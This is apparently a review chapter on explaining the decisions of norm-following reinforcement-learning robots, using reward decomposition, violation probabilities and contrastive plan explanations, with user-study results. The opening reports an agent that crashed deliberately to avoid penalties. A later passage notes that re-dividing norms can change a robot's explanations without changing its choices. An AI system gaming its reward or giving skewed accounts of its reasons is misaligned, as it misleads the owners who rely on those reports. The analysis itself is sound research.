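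The agent trained with HRA in effect crashed on purpose. Its RDX showed that it preferred doing nothing to firing an engine because doing nothing avoided the penalties for fuel, high speed and tilting, so it ended the run quickly. HRA's component values are poor predictions of what the agent will do next, but the bars still gave the correct reason for the choice, because the agent chose by the sum of those values. An RDX can therefore give the true reason for a decision even when its values wrongly predict what will follow. This matters a great deal for norms, because an owner may be satisfied to learn that the robot acted to prevent an injury, but would be less satisfied to learn that there was no risk of one.

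### From bars to sentences

Most people who live or work with a robot will not want to read bar charts. *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-level Robotic Explanations* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) turns the bars into sentences for two simulated robots. One is an arm that has to pick up coloured cubes, but no bowls, in rainbow order. The other is a flying robot that looks for flat, non-grey places to land. For each property, such as colour or shape, a neural network estimates a value for every pixel in an image of the scene. The robot then grasps or lands at the pixel where these values add up to the highest total.

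Lu and colleagues explain only whole grasps and landings. They argue that a small movement such as "move left" is hard to explain because it could serve several goals. The cleaning robot's individual steps are hard to explain for the same reason, since a step east could begin a trip to warn the person or to clean up another mess.

In one scene, the arm chose a blue cube with a value of 0.557 for colour and 0.516 for shape over a red cube with 0.017 for colour and 0.745 for shape. Subtracting the red cube's values from the blue cube's gives an RDX of +0.540 for colour and −0.229 for shape. A program then fills in the objects and their properties in a template to produce a sentence that reads roughly as follows: the robot chose the blue cube over the red one because of its colour, not its shape.

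With this template, the cleaning robot would report that it vacuumed the glass because of the norm against injury and not because of the norm against damage. This is correct but leaves out that the norm against damage counted against vacuuming. "Despite the damage to itself" would be better, and the MSX contains the information needed to say so. The template also omits the numbers, so the explanation reads the same whether the action won narrowly or clearly.

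Lu and colleagues also gave the values to ChatGPT so that people could ask questions in their own words. Their printed prompt mistakenly gives the difference in shape between the chosen cube and another blue cube as −0.09, when the values listed just before it give +0.09. With the differences as printed, the chosen cube would be worse on both properties. ChatGPT's answer to why the robot chose that cube was that it had the highest overall value, which sounds equally convincing with either figure. A program that fills in a template also makes mistakes, but it is easier to check.

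The arm did its task at least as well with the divided reward, choosing correctly in about 91 per cent of cases, compared with 88 per cent for an arm that learned from the undivided reward. Lu and colleagues did not test whether people understood the sentences. Saulières describes a 2021 study in which other researchers used RDX to compare two speeds, on four types of reward, for a robot collaborating with a person.

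### How finely to divide the norms

An MSX counts reasons, so it depends on what counts as one reason. Suppose the designer replaced the norm against damage with two norms, one for the robot's brushes and one for its motor, and the glass would harm both. As long as the two new penalties add up to 200, the totals stay the same and the robot acts exactly as before. But the explanation for warning rather than vacuuming can change:

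| Damage norm | MSX⁺ | v | MSX⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One norm, 200 | Damage | 0 | Cleaning |
| Brushes 100, motor 100 | Brushes and motor | 100 | Cleaning and interrupting |
| Brushes 120, motor 80 | Brushes | 0 | Cleaning |

The disadvantages of warning add up to 103.96 in every row. With an even split, each new norm counts for 100, which is not enough to outweigh them, so the MSX must include both. That raises v to 100. The dirty room counts for exactly 100 and so no longer outweighs v, which means the interruption must be added to the critical disadvantages. The MSX now contains every norm on which the two actions differ, so it is no shorter than the full list. With an uneven split, the brushes alone are enough and the motor is left out of the explanation, although the robot would still have damaged it by vacuuming.

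Merging norms can do more harm than splitting them. If a designer combined injury and damage into one safety norm, the bars for vacuuming the glass rather than ignoring it would be +1 for cleaning and +4,800 for safety. Vacuuming would then be better in every respect, and Juozapaitis and colleagues treat the MSX as empty in such a case. The explanation would show the owner no drawback to vacuuming, even though it had damaged the robot.

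A manufacturer could therefore change what its robots report about their choices without changing the choices. The best protection is to fix the division before anyone needs an explanation. The cleaning robot's reward divides naturally by norm, since each norm already has its own formula and weight, but the division then depends on whoever wrote the norms. Septon and colleagues suggest asking users which components they think in and dividing the reward to match. In *TalkToAgent*, a language model divides the reward, following instructions to give each component a short name and use a description of the system for guidance. If the model divided the same reward differently on another occasion, the MSX could change even though the agent hadn't.

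Showing the whole RDX avoids part of the problem. If a norm is split in two, the full bar chart shows two bars that add up to the original, so a careful reader can still recover it. But merging norms of opposite sign loses information in any format.

### The facts and the timing behind a bar

A bar of +5,000 for injury does not show what led the robot to expect an injury, which could be the glass, the person in the next room, or a faulty sensor reading. *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) makes this objection to reward decomposition in general, which shows how much each type of reward contributes but not which features of the state the estimates depend on.

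A common remedy is a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the input to which an estimate is most sensitive. Lu and colleagues found that these maps can mislead. They trained an agent to play *Gopher*, in which a farmer protects carrots by hitting a gopher and filling in its holes. In one state, just after the agent earned a reward for filling a hole, the saliency map for the value of the hole-filling component highlighted the scoreboard, even though the scoreboard changes as a result of the reward and cannot have caused it.

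Their own method, causal state distillation, trains a network to produce a mask for each type of reward. The mask hides part of the state. Training pushes the masks towards three properties:

- **Sufficiency:** what remains visible is enough to predict that type of reward.
- **Sparsity:** as little as possible remains visible.
- **Orthogonality:** the masks for different types of reward share as little information as possible.

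The encoder that feeds the masks also learns to ignore changes in parts of the image that should not matter. In *Gopher*, the masks highlighted relevant objects such as the farmer and the gopher, while a simpler version without these requirements sometimes highlighted a passing bird.

To check the masks, Lu and colleagues measured how often the agent chose the same action from the masked state as from the full one. It did so in about 85 per cent of cases in *Gopher* and 66 per cent in *Ms. Pac-Man*. In about a third of the *Ms. Pac-Man* decisions, the mask had removed something that affected the choice. Dropping the requirements that the masks be sparse and orthogonal raised the figure to 88 per cent in *Ms. Pac-Man* but lowered it to 80 per cent in *Gopher*.

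Lu and colleagues concede that the method has difficulty when rewards depend on each other, as in *Ms. Pac-Man*, where the player can eat ghosts only after eating a special pill. Norm violations often share a cause. The same piece of glass makes the room dirty and can injure the person or damage the robot, so all three masks would need to include it. Requiring the masks to overlap as little as possible discourages this.

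A robot that plans with a known model can use a simpler method to find out which facts mattered: change one fact and plan again. For example, if nobody could enter the room, the expected penalty for injury would be zero. Leaving the glass forever would then have a penalty of only 100, for the dirt, compared with 200 for vacuuming, so the robot would leave the glass. The robot can therefore truthfully report that it vacuumed because someone might have come in.

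The bars also don't show timing. In the comparison of warning with vacuuming, the 200 points for damage apply immediately, while the 100 points for cleaning are spread over an endless series of steps. Because of the discount factor, half of those 100 points come from the first 69 steps. An owner who will be home to sweep up the glass in ten minutes might consider most of that penalty irrelevant. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, 2025) splits the expected outcomes of an action into one value for each future time step, up to a chosen limit. The method also works for rejected actions, so it can show when two options start to differ.

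### What people understood

The bars are mathematically guaranteed to add up, but people may not learn anything from them. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested whether they do with 124 people at Oregon State University. They excluded computer science students and anyone who had taken an AI course.

The participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game. At each decision, the agent had to attack one of four objects on a map. It gained points for damaging or destroying enemies and lost points if it or its friends suffered damage. Its reward was split into six types. For each of the same 14 decisions, participants first predicted what the agent would attack and then saw what it did. Depending on their group, they were also shown reward bars for every action, saliency maps, both or neither. At the end, the participants described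 in writing how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

Only the people who saw both bars and saliency maps gave significantly better descriptions than the control group, who saw neither (p = .005, below the conventional .05 threshold for significance). When Anderson and colleagues pooled the groups, people who saw bars did better than those who did not (p = .0123), while the evidence that saliency maps helped was weaker (p = .0858). But the group that saw only bars did not significantly outperform the control group, so the study does not show that bars are enough by themselves.

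The bars did help some people notice hard-to-see things. Of the 46 participants who mentioned that the agent tried to maximise its score, 36 had seen bars. The bars also showed an error in the agent's estimates, which included large penalties for attacking friends even for actions that attacked enemies. After training, the agent attacked friends only when it had no other option, but its values were learned with decomposed SARSA and still included the random attacks on friends from training. Eight participants noticed this overestimate, and all of them had seen bars, though most people who saw bars missed it. Similarly, if a robot wrongly predicted that it would injure people, its owner could find the error in the bars but probably would not.

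Predictions were less encouraging. Accuracy varied greatly from one decision to the next, and no group improved over time:

- At four of the 14 decisions, at least 75 per cent of the control group predicted correctly without any explanation.
- At two decisions, the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies. All groups did worse than random guessing, and at one of these decisions everyone who had seen only bars was wrong.
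- At another, the agent attacked an enemy elsewhere instead of saving a friend, and 77 per cent of the participants got it wrong.
- At three decisions, the group with both explanations did worst and the control group did best.

Anderson and colleagues attributed the last result to overload. One participant who was given both explanations complained that it was "confusing all around". That group ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. Prediction is a demanding test, however, because participants saw the bars for past decisions and had to predict new decisions. An RDX is meant to explain one choice between two actions, and someone could understand it perfectly and still be unable to predict the next choice.

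Septon and colleagues tested whether bars for single decisions work better alongside a summary of the agent's overall behaviour. After excluding careless answers, they had 127 participants for a driving game and 159 for *Ms. Pac-Man*. Half the groups saw bars. Within each half, one group saw situations where the agent's choice made a large difference, and the other saw typical situations. Participants then judged which of two rewards an agent cared about more, such as driving fast or staying in the right-hand lane.

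Bars significantly improved these judgements in both games. Choosing important situations helped only in *Ms. Pac-Man*, and combining the two brought no significant overall improvement over bars alone. The combination may have helped when an agent's priorities were close together. For a driving agent that earned 8 points for speed and 5 for changing lanes, people with bars and important situations were right 55 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for those with bars and typical situations, but the margins of error overlap, so this evidence is weak. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the task may have favoured the bars, since people were asked which reward component mattered more and the bars come close to showing this directly.

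Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, used similar driving agents and added videos. Each video shows what the agent did next to what would have happened if it had taken its second-best action and then driven on as usual for seven steps. In the first study, 115 people each saw one type of explanation. In the second, 49 people saw all three types except the plain summary. The table gives the share of correct judgements about the agents' priorities:

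| Explanation | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of behaviour only | 0.31 | – |
| Videos of the alternative | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Reward bars | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Bars and videos | 0.64 | 0.63 |

The combination was clearly better than either part, and the difference was significant in both studies. In the second study, everyone saw the combination last and may have learned from the earlier explanations, but the first study did not have this problem. When asked which explanation they preferred, 26 of the 49 participants in the second study still ranked the combination last, and 28 ranked the videos first. People's preferences are therefore a poor guide to which explanation a robot should give.

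None of these three studies showed participants an MSX, so they provide no evidence that the shorter explanation is easier to understand. They also didn't ask participants whether the agent had made the right choice, which the owner of a damaged robot would want to judge. Comparisons with another method's explanations are also scarce in the field as a whole, appearing in only 55 of the 238 papers in Saulières's survey.

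Videos would also work less well for the cleaning robot than for the driving agents. If the robot ignored the glass for one step and then followed its usual policy, the person would have a one in eight chance of walking in during that step. Seven out of eight such videos would show the robot vacuuming the glass a moment later with nobody hurt, while the bar for injury would be +5,000 in every case.

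## How can the chance of a violation be shown apart from its severity?

A bar of +5,000 may represent a 12.5 per cent chance of one injury, a 6.25 per cent chance that two people walk in together and both get hurt, or the certain violation of a lesser norm. Because of the discount factor, an injury that is certain to happen 207 steps from now would also produce a bar of about +5,000. An owner might accept some of these possibilities and refuse others.

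Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, prefer to say that risk is probability *and* consequence. They object to the common saying that it is probability times consequence, because this equates an unlikely disaster with a likely nuisance, and these are "clearly not the same thing at all". They describe risk with a list of scenarios, each with its own likelihood and damage. The European Union's AI Act also keeps the two apart. It defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity, but gives no rule for combining them (European Commission, *Article 3*).

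### Counting violations

Dividing a norm's component value by its weight removes the severity. What remains is the expected discounted count of violations, N_c, which a planner can also compute directly:

N_c(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) × [v_c(s, a, s′) + γ N_c(s′, π(s′))]

Here v_c is 1 if the step violates norm c and 0 if it does not. This is the equation for component values with the weight taken out. For the broken glass, it gives these counts:

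| Option | Norm | Penalty | Weight | Discounted count | Chance of at least one violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the glass for one step | Injury | 5,000 | 40,000 | 0.125 | 12.5% |
| Vacuum the glass | Damage | 200 | 200 | 1 | 100% |
| Warn, then leave the glass | Interrupting | 3.96 | 5 | 0.792 | 80% |
| Warn, then leave the glass | Cleaning | 100 | 1 | 100 | 100% |
| Leave the glass for ever, no warning | Injury | about 259,700 | 40,000 | 6.49 | 100% |

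In the last row, the person keeps walking in and out of the room, and in Kasenberg and Scheutz's simulation the glass injures them each time they enter. The count of 6.49 is too large to be mistaken for a probability. The count of 0.792 for interrupting is easier to misread because it looks like a probability and is close to the correct one.

Counting violations is useful in training. *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that a learning agent gets a finer training signal from how often it broke a rule than from whether it broke the rule. But an owner deciding whether to let the robot near a child will probably want to know the chance that anyone gets hurt at all.

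### The chance of at least one violation

To get that chance, the planner has to stop counting at the first violation:

P_c(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) × [v_c(s, a, s′) + (1 − v_c(s, a, s′)) × P_c(s′, π(s′))]

If the step violates the norm, the bracket equals 1 and later steps add nothing. If it does not, the bracket equals the chance of a later violation. There is no discount factor, so a violation counts in full whenever it happens.

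Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, get the same result by ending the run whenever the system enters an error state. Their example is a plant that can explode. A large enough penalty will generally make a controller avoid explosions, but they point out that the probability of one remains unknown. They also think it is inappropriate to combine the penalty for an explosion with the plant's yield when lives are at stake.

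A lasting hazard will almost always hurt someone eventually, so the robot also has to state a period. For a period of n steps, the planner starts with a chance of zero for no steps and applies the equation n times. While the glass stays on the floor, each round gives

Pₙ = 0.125 + 0.875 × Pₙ₋₁

which works out as 1 − 0.875ⁿ. The expected number of entries, without discounting, grows differently:

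| Steps the glass stays | Chance that the person has entered at least once | Expected number of entries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 0.125 |
| 5 | 49% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 74% | 0.86 |
| 50 | 99.9% | 3.4 |

The two columns are close at first because the person has had little time to leave and come back. After that, the chance levels off below 100 per cent while the count keeps rising. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, show that the chance of any violation is never higher than the expected undiscounted count. A robot that reported the undiscounted count as a chance would therefore exaggerate the danger but never understate it. A discounted count can understate it, as it does for interrupting, where the count is 0.792 and the true chance is 0.8.

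Wachi and colleagues describe finding the best policy under a limit on this probability as quite challenging, and most researchers use approximations such as the count instead. Explaining a policy is easier than planning one because the robot already has its policy, so the equation for P_c is linear and takes about as much computation to solve as one more component value. Without a discount factor, however, the equation can have several solutions. Once the glass is gone, for instance, it reduces to the chance of injury equalling itself, which is true of any value. Starting from zero and updating repeatedly leads to the correct solution.

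The robot must also say which policy a figure describes. The 74 per cent chance is for a robot that leaves the glass alone for ten steps. If the owner asks why the robot did not wait a moment, the chance to give is 12.5 per cent, because the robot would have vacuumed one step later.

### What discounting does to reported harm

*Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) relates discounting to a run that ends at a random time. With γ = 0.99, a discounted count equals the ordinary expected count in a run that has a 1 per cent chance of ending after every step, and so lasts 100 steps on average. This is why the discounted count for leaving the glass for ever, 6.49, is almost the same as the expected number of entries in the first 100 steps, 6.5.

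Few owners would guess that the robot's figures assume such a world. An injury that was certain to happen in 100 steps would have a discounted count of 0.37, and an owner who read this as a probability would think the injury probably wouldn't happen. Kasenberg and Scheutz had doubts about the discount themselves, and a report to the owner can avoid it by covering a fixed period, such as the next hour.

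When a robot reports undiscounted chances, the figures no longer add up to the total the planner used to choose. The 80 per cent chance of interrupting, multiplied by the weight of 5, gives 4 points, but the planner used 3.96. The gap is trivial here but grows with the delay, so the robot should also be able to show the discounted bars.

### Violations that occur together

Even if the owner knows the correct probability of violating each norm, they cannot tell from these probabilities whether the violations would happen together. Suppose the robot could clear up the glass in two ways, each with a 10 per cent chance of damaging the robot and a 10 per cent chance of injuring the person. In plan A, a single accident in which the glass shatters further would cause both the damage and the injury. In plan B, the damage and the injury would come from separate accidents that cannot both happen.

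| What happens | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| No violation | 90% | 80% |
| Damage only | 0% | 10% |
| Injury only | 0% | 10% |
| Damage and injury | 10% | 0% |

Both plans have an expected penalty of 20 for damage and 4,000 for injury, so their bars match and the planner ranks them equally. Yet something goes wrong twice as often under plan B. Some people would choose plan A for that reason. Others might choose plan B because, if the person got hurt, the robot would still work and could call for help.

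The component values add up because expectation is linear, but they don't show how the violations depend on each other. To find this out, the planner can add a marker to the state for each norm, recording whether the robot has violated it yet, and then compute the chance of each combination of markers. Four norms have sixteen combinations, so the model becomes at most sixteen times larger. The planner can also use these combinations to work out the distribution of the total cost, which matters if the robot is meant to avoid worst cases.

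Kaplan and Garrick's list of scenarios has the same form, and they insist that no event appear under two headings. They extend the list to cover several kinds of damage. For example, their table for a 1,000-mile rail shipment of spent nuclear fuel gives the probability that at least a certain number of people receive at least a certain dose of radiation. It shows the chance of a small dose for many people separately from the chance of a large dose for a few, which a single expected dose would combine.

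### Events, measurements and degrees

A probability works well for an injury, which either happens or does not, but poorly for the cleaning norm, because it leaves out how long the room stays dirty. If the robot leaves the glass, the chance that the room is dirty at some point is 100 per cent, whether the owner sweeps up in a minute or in a month.

Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020) distinguish three kinds of quantity in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* and use different wording for each. Their robot drives through a building and tries to arrive quickly, avoid collisions and keep out of private areas. The last column below applies their distinction to the cleaning robot.

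| Kind of quantity | Wording for the building robot | Counterpart for the cleaning robot |
|---|---|---|
| Counted event | "the expected number of collisions is 0.8" | Injuries |
| Standard measurement | "the expected travel time is 10 minutes" | How long the room stays dirty |
| Graded property | "non-intrusive at 5 locations and somewhat intrusive at 2 locations" | How much an interruption disturbs the person |

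Intrusiveness is a graded property that no instrument measures, so the designer assigns a penalty to each degree of it and the planner adds the penalties up. If "somewhat intrusive" scored 1 and "very intrusive" scored 3, a total of 3 could mean three somewhat intrusive visits or one very intrusive visit. Sukkerd and colleagues conclude that such a sum has no well-defined meaning for a listener, so their program treats each degree as a separate event and reports the expected number of occurrences of each.

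The same method would help with injuries. In the cleaning example, a scratched toe and a severed tendon both count as a single violation with a weight of 40,000. That weight is the robot's only information about severity, so no later calculation can recover how bad an injury would be. If the designer treated minor and serious injuries as separate violations with their own weights, the robot could report the chance of each.

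The wording for collisions can still be misunderstood. An expected number of 0.8 could mean an 80 per cent chance of one collision or a 20 per cent chance of four. Sukkerd and colleagues do not use discounting, so the number is a true average, but the robot would need the first-violation equation to tell people how likely it is to hit anything.

### When a violation is expected

Splitting a value by time step makes both the delay and the discount visible. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, illustrate this with a drone that can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, going up has a value of 3.26 and going down 3.52. Their method, temporal reward decomposition, replaces these totals with lists of expected rewards:

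- Up: 0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26
- Down: 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81

The drone would collect 4 points either way and prefers the coins only because they come sooner.

To learn such lists, Towers and colleagues give the agent's neural network one output for each of the next N steps and another for all later steps. After each step, the training target is the reward just received, followed by the discounted list for the next state, shifted by one place. They retrained existing agents for three Atari games this way, and the new agents scored close to the old ones, though training was about 10 per cent slower.

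If a reward can only be 0 or 1, its undiscounted expected value at a given step is the probability of receiving it at that step. In *Space Invaders*, the agent was confident of a reward after 6 and 15 steps, but its expectations for later rewards were spread over several steps. Penalties for violating a norm are similar, since at each step they are either zero or the norm's weight. However, the planner would first have to split the values by norm as well as by time step, and Towers and colleagues leave combining the two to future work.

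Ruggeri's temporal policy decomposition can already show the chance of a violation apart from its severity. It predicts the probability of any chosen event at each future step, without discounting. If the events cover every possibility, never overlap, and each have a fixed reward, then multiplying each event's probability by its reward and adding the results gives the expected reward for that step. For the cleaning robot, the events would be combinations of violations, such as "dirty room and injury", so the probabilities would also show which violations occur together.

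Ruggeri tested the method on a simulated taxi that has to fetch a passenger before it runs out of fuel. Each move has a 10 per cent chance of getting stuck in traffic, which uses fuel without moving the taxi. In one state, the best move was south, which would probably get the passenger aboard after two steps. The event probabilities showed that this plan also had about a 50 per cent chance of running out of fuel at the sixth step. Going east first was no safer overall and took longer, so south was still better. But someone who saw only that south had the higher value would be unlikely to guess that it failed about half the time.

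Adding up the probability of a violation at each step gives the expected number of violations, not the chance that at least one happens. To get that chance, the designer has to count only the *first* violation, which requires the state to record whether one has already happened.

Timing also explains why the damage bar is only −2 when the robot compares vacuuming now with vacuuming one step later. Splitting the bar by time shows a penalty of 200 now against one of 198 at the next step. Towers and colleagues found the same pattern in the game *Seaquest*, where firing immediately instead of waiting brought a reward forward but made no lasting difference.

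### Errors in the probabilities

All these figures depend on the model's probabilities, which may be wrong. Kaplan and Garrick distinguish frequency from probability, which people often confuse. A frequency is how often something happens, such as how often the person changes rooms, while a probability, in their usage, is a degree of confidence. Because one can be more or less confident about a frequency, they describe risk with a family of curves instead of a single curve.

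For the cleaning robot, this could be a range. Suppose the designer had watched the person for 80 time steps and seen 10 changes of room. The best estimate is 0.125, but a standard 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.07 to 0.22. The consequences are large:

- The chance of an injury in one step is between 7 and 22 per cent.
- The chance within ten steps is between about 50 and 90 per cent.
- The injury bar is between about 2,800 and 8,600 points.

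The robot would vacuum the glass anywhere in this range. Waiting one step reduces the damage penalty by 2 points but adds 1 point for dirt, so waiting could only be better if the chance of an injury in that step were below 1 in 40,000. The best choice can therefore be clear even when the chance of injury is quite uncertain, and the robot should tell its owner both how clear the choice is and how uncertain the danger is.

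A robot can also estimate probabilities by simulating many runs and counting the violations, but accurate estimates require a large number of runs. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) trains a humanoid robot and a drone using a bound in which the number of runs grows with the inverse square of the permitted error. For a yes-or-no outcome, a standard bound of this kind requires about 18,000 runs to get within one percentage point with 95 per cent confidence, and a hundred times as many to get within a tenth of a point. Small errors matter when the weight is 40,000, because one percentage point is worth 400 points, twice the penalty for damage. Even if 1,000 runs contain no injury, the true chance could still be as high as 0.3 per cent. More runs also cannot correct errors in how the simulator models people's movements.

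Learned probabilities can look more accurate than they are. Ruggeri compared the taxi's predictions with exact values and found them accurate. For running out of fuel after the chosen actions, the typical error was only about 0.2 percentage points, but the largest was 17 points, and for rejected actions the largest was 34. The average error can be small even when predictions of rare events are poor, because the correct probability is nearly always close to zero. Most of the errors were underestimates, which are worse than overestimates when the norm is against injury. Ruggeri attributes them partly to starting all the estimates at zero.

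Ruggeri suggests using conformal prediction to add intervals, with widths based on the errors in cases with known answers. This method usually guarantees that a certain share of all the intervals will contain the true value, so the intervals could still miss it where the errors are worst.

No interval covers an event that the designer left out of the model. Kaplan and Garrick recommend adding a category, with its own probability, for everything the analysts have not thought of. In the phone call scenario, the injury bar for warning the person is zero because a warned person in the model always walks through the room safely, but real people forget warnings. Warning scores 96.04 points more than vacuuming, and a 0.24 per cent chance that the person steps on the glass anyway would eliminate that difference.

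## How can the robot show what it gave up?

An explanation of a single action compares two first steps and assumes that the robot behaves as usual afterwards. For the owner of the damaged vacuum cleaner, this shrinks the damage bar to −2, because the robot would otherwise have vacuumed the glass one step later. The owner probably wanted to know what would have happened if the robot had stayed off the glass altogether. That takes a different decision at every later step too, so to answer, the robot has to compare its whole policy, or plan, with another one.

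Sukkerd and colleagues base their explanations on this comparison, which they name as the main difference between their work and reward decomposition. Their robot moves through a building and may take a detour to avoid obstacles and private areas. Someone who sees only the detour and its expected travel time and collisions cannot tell whether a better route existed. The robot therefore also shows a faster route that it rejected, and what would have been worse about that route.

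### Finding the rejected plan

The rejected plan has to be a sensible one, since almost any plan looks good next to a route that is slower and also causes more collisions. Sukkerd and colleagues use only Pareto-optimal plans, which cannot be improved on one concern without getting worse on another. For each concern, such as travel time, the program searches for a plan that does better than the robot's own:

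1. It takes the expected travel time of the robot's plan and subtracts a chosen improvement, δ. The result, θ, is the limit for the alternative.
2. It reduces the weight of travel time to a small positive number and leaves the other weights alone.
3. It finds the plan with the lowest weighted cost among those that stay within the limit.

The limit guarantees the improvement, so the other weights determine how much the robot gives up to get it. The reduced weight must stay above zero, or the program might return a slower plan that is no better in any other way.

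The third step is a constrained optimisation. For every state s and action a, the program chooses a number x(s, a), which is how often the robot can expect to take that action in that state during the trip. Both the cost and the limit then become simple sums:

minimise Σ x(s, a) × C(s, a)

subject to Σ x(s, a) × q(s, a) ≤ θ

Here C is the reweighted cost of one step, and q is the travel time the step is expected to add. Further constraints ensure that the trip is possible by requiring the robot to leave each state as often as it enters it, except at the start and the goal. Finally, yes-or-no variables allow only one action per state. Without them, the solution would often be a randomised policy, which Sukkerd and colleagues exclude because it is harder to describe and less suitable for a trip the robot makes only once.

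The robot uses a template to put the result into words. It says that another plan, which it shows on a map, would improve some things by certain amounts but make others worse, and that the gain is not worth the loss. For example, it may reject a route that is 5 minutes shorter because the expected number of collisions would be 0.4 higher. If a concern does not conflict with any other, the robot reports that its plan already achieves the best possible value for that concern.

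In the second glass scenario, the robot warns the person and leaves the glass on the floor. Its expected penalties for injury and damage are zero, so it would report that these could not be lower. Suppose the robot then searches for a plan that never interrupts the call, and for one that removes the glass at once. In both cases, the plan with the lowest expected penalty is to vacuum. The robot would explain that it could have cleaned the room without disturbing anyone, but would have damaged itself.

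This does not help an owner who wonders why the robot did not leave the glass and keep quiet. That plan is Pareto-optimal too, since it avoids both the damage and the interruption. But the search returns only one plan per norm, and vacuuming has a far lower total than letting the person walk into the glass.

### How different the alternative should be

The choice of δ determines what people can learn from the comparison. In the first glass scenario, where the robot cannot warn anyone, it vacuums at once. The table compares this with two alternatives that would reduce the damage penalty, assuming that the model keeps track of time so that a plan can include a delay:

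| Plan | Cleaning | Damage | Injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum at once (the robot's plan) | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| Vacuum one step late | 1 | 198 | 5,000 |
| Never vacuum | 100 | 0 | about 259,700 |

If δ is 2 points, the program returns the second plan, and the owner again sees a damage bar of −2. If δ is 200 points, it returns the third plan. The robot can then explain that it could have avoided all damage by leaving the glass, but the room would have stayed dirty and the person would have stepped on the glass six or seven times in the first 100 steps.

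Sukkerd and colleagues warn that a very small δ tends to produce a plan with almost the same consequences as the robot's own, which may not help people understand the trade-off. If δ is very large, there may be no plan that improves that much. They therefore treat θ as a soft limit. The alternative plan may miss θ, with a penalty that grows with the gap, but it must not do worse on that concern than the robot's plan.

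The penalty needs tuning as well. If it is too weak, the optimal solution is still the robot's own plan, which leaves no alternative to contrast with it. Sukkerd and colleagues leave open how to set δ and the penalty, but suggest that δ could come from the user's question. An owner who asks how the robot could have avoided any damage has in effect set δ to 200.

### Judging whether a plan fits one's priorities

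Sukkerd and colleagues tested these explanations on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They recruited 106 people and analysed the answers of the 99 whose answers passed basic checks. The participants imagined sending the robot to deliver a package. Each received a set of priorities in dollars, such as $1 per second of travel time. For each of three building maps, they judged whether the robot's proposed route was the best available for those priorities, and rated their confidence from 0 to 4.

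The study had 48 different questions, built from 16 sets of priorities. The robot had planned with the participant's priorities in half the questions and with different ones in the other half. Everyone saw the route on the map, along with its travel time, expected collisions and intrusiveness. Fifty of the 99 participants also saw one to three rejected routes with an explanation of each.

The odds of a correct answer were 3.8 times as high with explanations as without (95 per cent interval 2.03 to 7.12). Confidence was 0.42 points higher (0.09 to 0.74). Odds are the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, so people were not 3.8 times as likely to be right, although the paper's discussion puts it that way. The regression results imply roughly these chances of a correct answer for a typical participant and question:

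| Robot's priorities | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the participant's | 68% | 89% |
| Different | 44% | 75% |

Mismatched priorities were harder to spot, with the odds of a correct answer about 0.36 times those for matched priorities (0.19 to 0.70). Without explanations, people did no better than guessing when the priorities were mismatched, yet they were about as confident as when the priorities matched. This is worrying because an owner would need to notice a mismatch. The explanations probably helped because showing that the proposed route is not the best requires finding a better one, and most people will struggle to do that on a map on their own.

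The dollar amounts made the task easier than it would be at home. Participants could calculate the cost of every route, but few owners have a price in mind for a dirty floor or a broken vacuum cleaner. The researchers also set the priorities, so the study does not show whether such explanations help people work out their own. Participants judged a proposed route by its expected consequences, and nobody had to judge a robot that had just hit someone.

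The building robot's plans are also easy to draw, since a line on a map shows most of what it will do. The cleaning robot's plan, however, branches whenever the person moves or makes a mess. Sukkerd and colleagues did not try to summarise such policies in general.

### Letting the question choose the alternative

The shopping robot that can afford only one of two items gets its alternative from the user's question. Kasenberg, Thielstrom and Scheutz (2020), in *Generating Explanations for Temporal Logic Planner Decisions*, describe how it does this. Language software translates the question into a statement in temporal logic, and the robot then goes through up to four steps:

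1. It checks whether the statement is true. If the user asks why it didn't buy anything, it replies that it bought the glasses.
2. It checks whether things could have been otherwise. If the user asks why it didn't buy everything, it replies that this was impossible.
3. If an alternative was possible, the robot makes it an objective that outranks all its norms, and plans again. The result is the best course of events in which the user's alternative comes true.
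4. It compares the norms broken in this imagined course with those it actually broke.

When the user asks why the robot did not leave with everything, the third step produces a course of action in which the robot takes both items, pays for the watch and steals the glasses. It pays for the watch because the planner still avoids every violation it can. The robot can then explain that stealing the glasses is worse than leaving without the watch. For each violation, the program also finds the smallest set of facts that proves it. For the theft, those facts are that the robot has left the shop, is holding the glasses and has not bought them.

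The robot's answers do not always justify its choice. If the user asks why it bought the glasses, it answers that it could have bought the watch instead without breaking a more important rule.

This approach would suit the owner who wonders why the robot did not leave the glass and keep quiet. The robot would plan again with those two demands and find that the person could get hurt. However, the owner has to think of the alternative, whereas Sukkerd and colleagues' program can suggest one the owner had not considered.

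The evidence that these answers help people is weaker than the evidence for rejected routes. In the 2019 test by Kasenberg and colleagues, each participant read five conversations with one version of the robot, then rated on a five-point scale how well they understood it, how well they knew how it makes decisions, and how much they trusted it to obey norms in a principled way. People trusted the robot more when it gave full answers than when it gave literal renderings of its formulas (p = .004). The difference in trust between full answers and vague replies was not quite significant (p = .060).

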